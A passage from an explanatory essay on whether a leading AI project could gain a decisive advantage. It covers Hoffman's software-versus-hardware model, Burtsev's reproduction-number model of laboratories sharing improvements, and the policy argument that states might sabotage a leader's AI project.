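The exponents α and β indicate how much software and hardware contribute to the project's intelligence. The project can work on improving its software or work for customers to earn money for hardware, and its intelligence grows fastest if it spends α/(α + β) of its effort on software. If both contribute equally, it should spend half its effort working for customers. If α is three times β, it should spend only a quarter. The price of hardware doesn't affect the split, even if it falls steadily.

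The more a project gains from its secret software, the more it resembles the isolated self-improver imagined by people who expect an overwhelming advantage. If projects instead license their algorithms to one another, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever that is profitable. Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely in that case.

Hoffman's condition is a sound objection to inferring dominance directly from rapid self-improvement. His model is less useful for predicting what will happen, because it contains no rivals and he does not estimate α or β. It also leaves out a company's option to sell last year's AI model to pay for chips while using this year's for its own research. The company then gets much of the benefit of trade without giving its rivals its best tool, although they can still learn from the older one.

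### When improvements spread between laboratories

Burtsev's model deals with rivals directly. It begins with a single laboratory and a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of that benefit that carries over into the next system. The rest is lost, for instance because nobody has time to test the AI's ideas. The parameter σ is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

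In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so the reproduction number starts at 0.75. It climbs slightly above 1 as the laboratory gets better at using its AI's work, then falls because the remaining research has become harder.

Small differences in capability grow from one development cycle to the next when the reproduction number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. A small lead over an otherwise identical rival is one of these differences, so in this model it also grows or shrinks depending on the reproduction number. More computing power or staff makes everything happen sooner, but in the simplest version of the model it doesn't change the reproduction number.

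The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a lead can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, a lead takes at least ten months to double, however much computing power the leader has. (Burtsev's scale is logarithmic, so doubling a lead means going from twice as capable as the rival to four times as capable.)

Burtsev then considers several connected laboratories. Suppose there are two, and each improvement at one leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Neither could keep the process going alone, since 0.6 is less than 1. Together they get 1.1 further improvements from each improvement, so their gains grow by 10% per cycle. It hardly matters which laboratory made the original improvement, because after two cycles both have benefited almost equally.

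Now suppose each improvement at laboratory A leads to 1.1 further improvements there, each improvement at laboratory B leads to 0.6 there, and each improvement at either laboratory leads to only 0.05 at the other. The gains again grow by about 10% per cycle, but B's gains settle at about a tenth of A's. An outsider who saw only the overall pace of progress could not tell this case from the previous one, although A pulls ahead only in this one.

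The growth factor of 1.1 is the spectral radius of the matrix that contains all these numbers. Burtsev proves that the spectral radius can exceed 1 even if every laboratory's own number is below 1.

Burtsev also simulates three arrangements, each beginning in 2026. The table gives the years until the first competitor reaches human-level AI and then superintelligence. He places these at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit of the current approach to AI.

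| Arrangement | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Years in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

In the closed arrangement, the leading laboratory has a reproduction number of exactly 1, the other two are below 1, and they share little. The gaps between them gradually widen. In the open arrangement, all three laboratories are below 1 on their own but share a lot. They reach superintelligence about four years sooner than the closed laboratories, even though Burtsev gives them 20% less research effort and a longer development cycle. The rival blocs put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories, but their improvements take a year to have an effect.

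Burtsev says all these numbers are illustrative, so the table is not evidence that openness would be faster. If the open laboratories exchanged less, openness could be slower. The model is more useful for showing that someone should measure how much of one laboratory's improvement reaches the others.

In the model, followers can also catch up if the leader approaches the limit of what present methods can do. Research then becomes so hard that the reproduction number falls towards zero and the leader slows down. But a scientific breakthrough can raise the limit and start another period of rapid growth, and the leader may be the one to make it.

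### Sabotage and threats

Rivals who can't catch up could try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states would do this. A government that expects a rival state to acquire superintelligent AI has to fear for its own survival, whether or not the rival keeps control of it. It could therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres.

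Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that the threat of sabotage can discourage any of them from racing for dominance. To make the stand-off more stable, they suggest that states build data centres far from cities, agree on ways to inspect one another's projects and make clear how they would escalate.

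Sabotage raises the leader's hazard rate, which is its chance of being stopped in any given month. A company that may lose its market to a faster rival faces the same kind of risk. Suppose a leader needs 12 months to turn its lead into an overwhelming advantage, and its rivals have a 10% chance each month of stopping it. It then has only a 28% chance of finishing. If faster AI cuts the time to three months, the chance rises to 73%. A leader that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry and to hide what it is doing, which makes the stand-off less stable.

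Rivals probably wouldn't know when to act. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not a better training method used inside it. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could only roughly estimate Anthropic's acceleration. A foreign intelligence service could easily miss a decisive advance, or raise a false alarm that leads to an attack. Inspections would help, but each side would have to show the other some of the secrets that give it an advantage.

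The analogy with nuclear weapons is also weak because nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the leader has done anything so obvious. At that stage, the leader's AI is still improving in small steps and its customers are using it to write software. A government would have to choose some moment in this gradual process to risk war with a nuclear power, and the leader may reasonably doubt that it would.

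Even successful sabotage may not erase the lead. If the follower is four months behind, an attack that ruins one month of the leader's training still leaves the leader three months ahead. Destroying a data centre that takes two years to replace could do far more damage, but the leader can store copies of its model elsewhere and spread its training over many sites. Stealing the model might help a rival more than destroying it, since theft removes most of the lag at once.

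These objections make sabotage an unreliable protection, but the leader still can't ignore it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need only show that an attack is likely and harmful enough to make a government hesitate. Their argument is less useful to the leader's domestic competitors. A laboratory in California that falls behind its neighbour can't threaten it with a military attack, and has to hope that regulators or courts intervene or that it can build a better model itself.

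The leader's AI may also help it defend itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations used it to find and fix flaws before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Fixing such flaws makes sabotage harder, but it also protects everyone else who uses the same software, including rivals that a leader with the only such AI might have wanted to attack.
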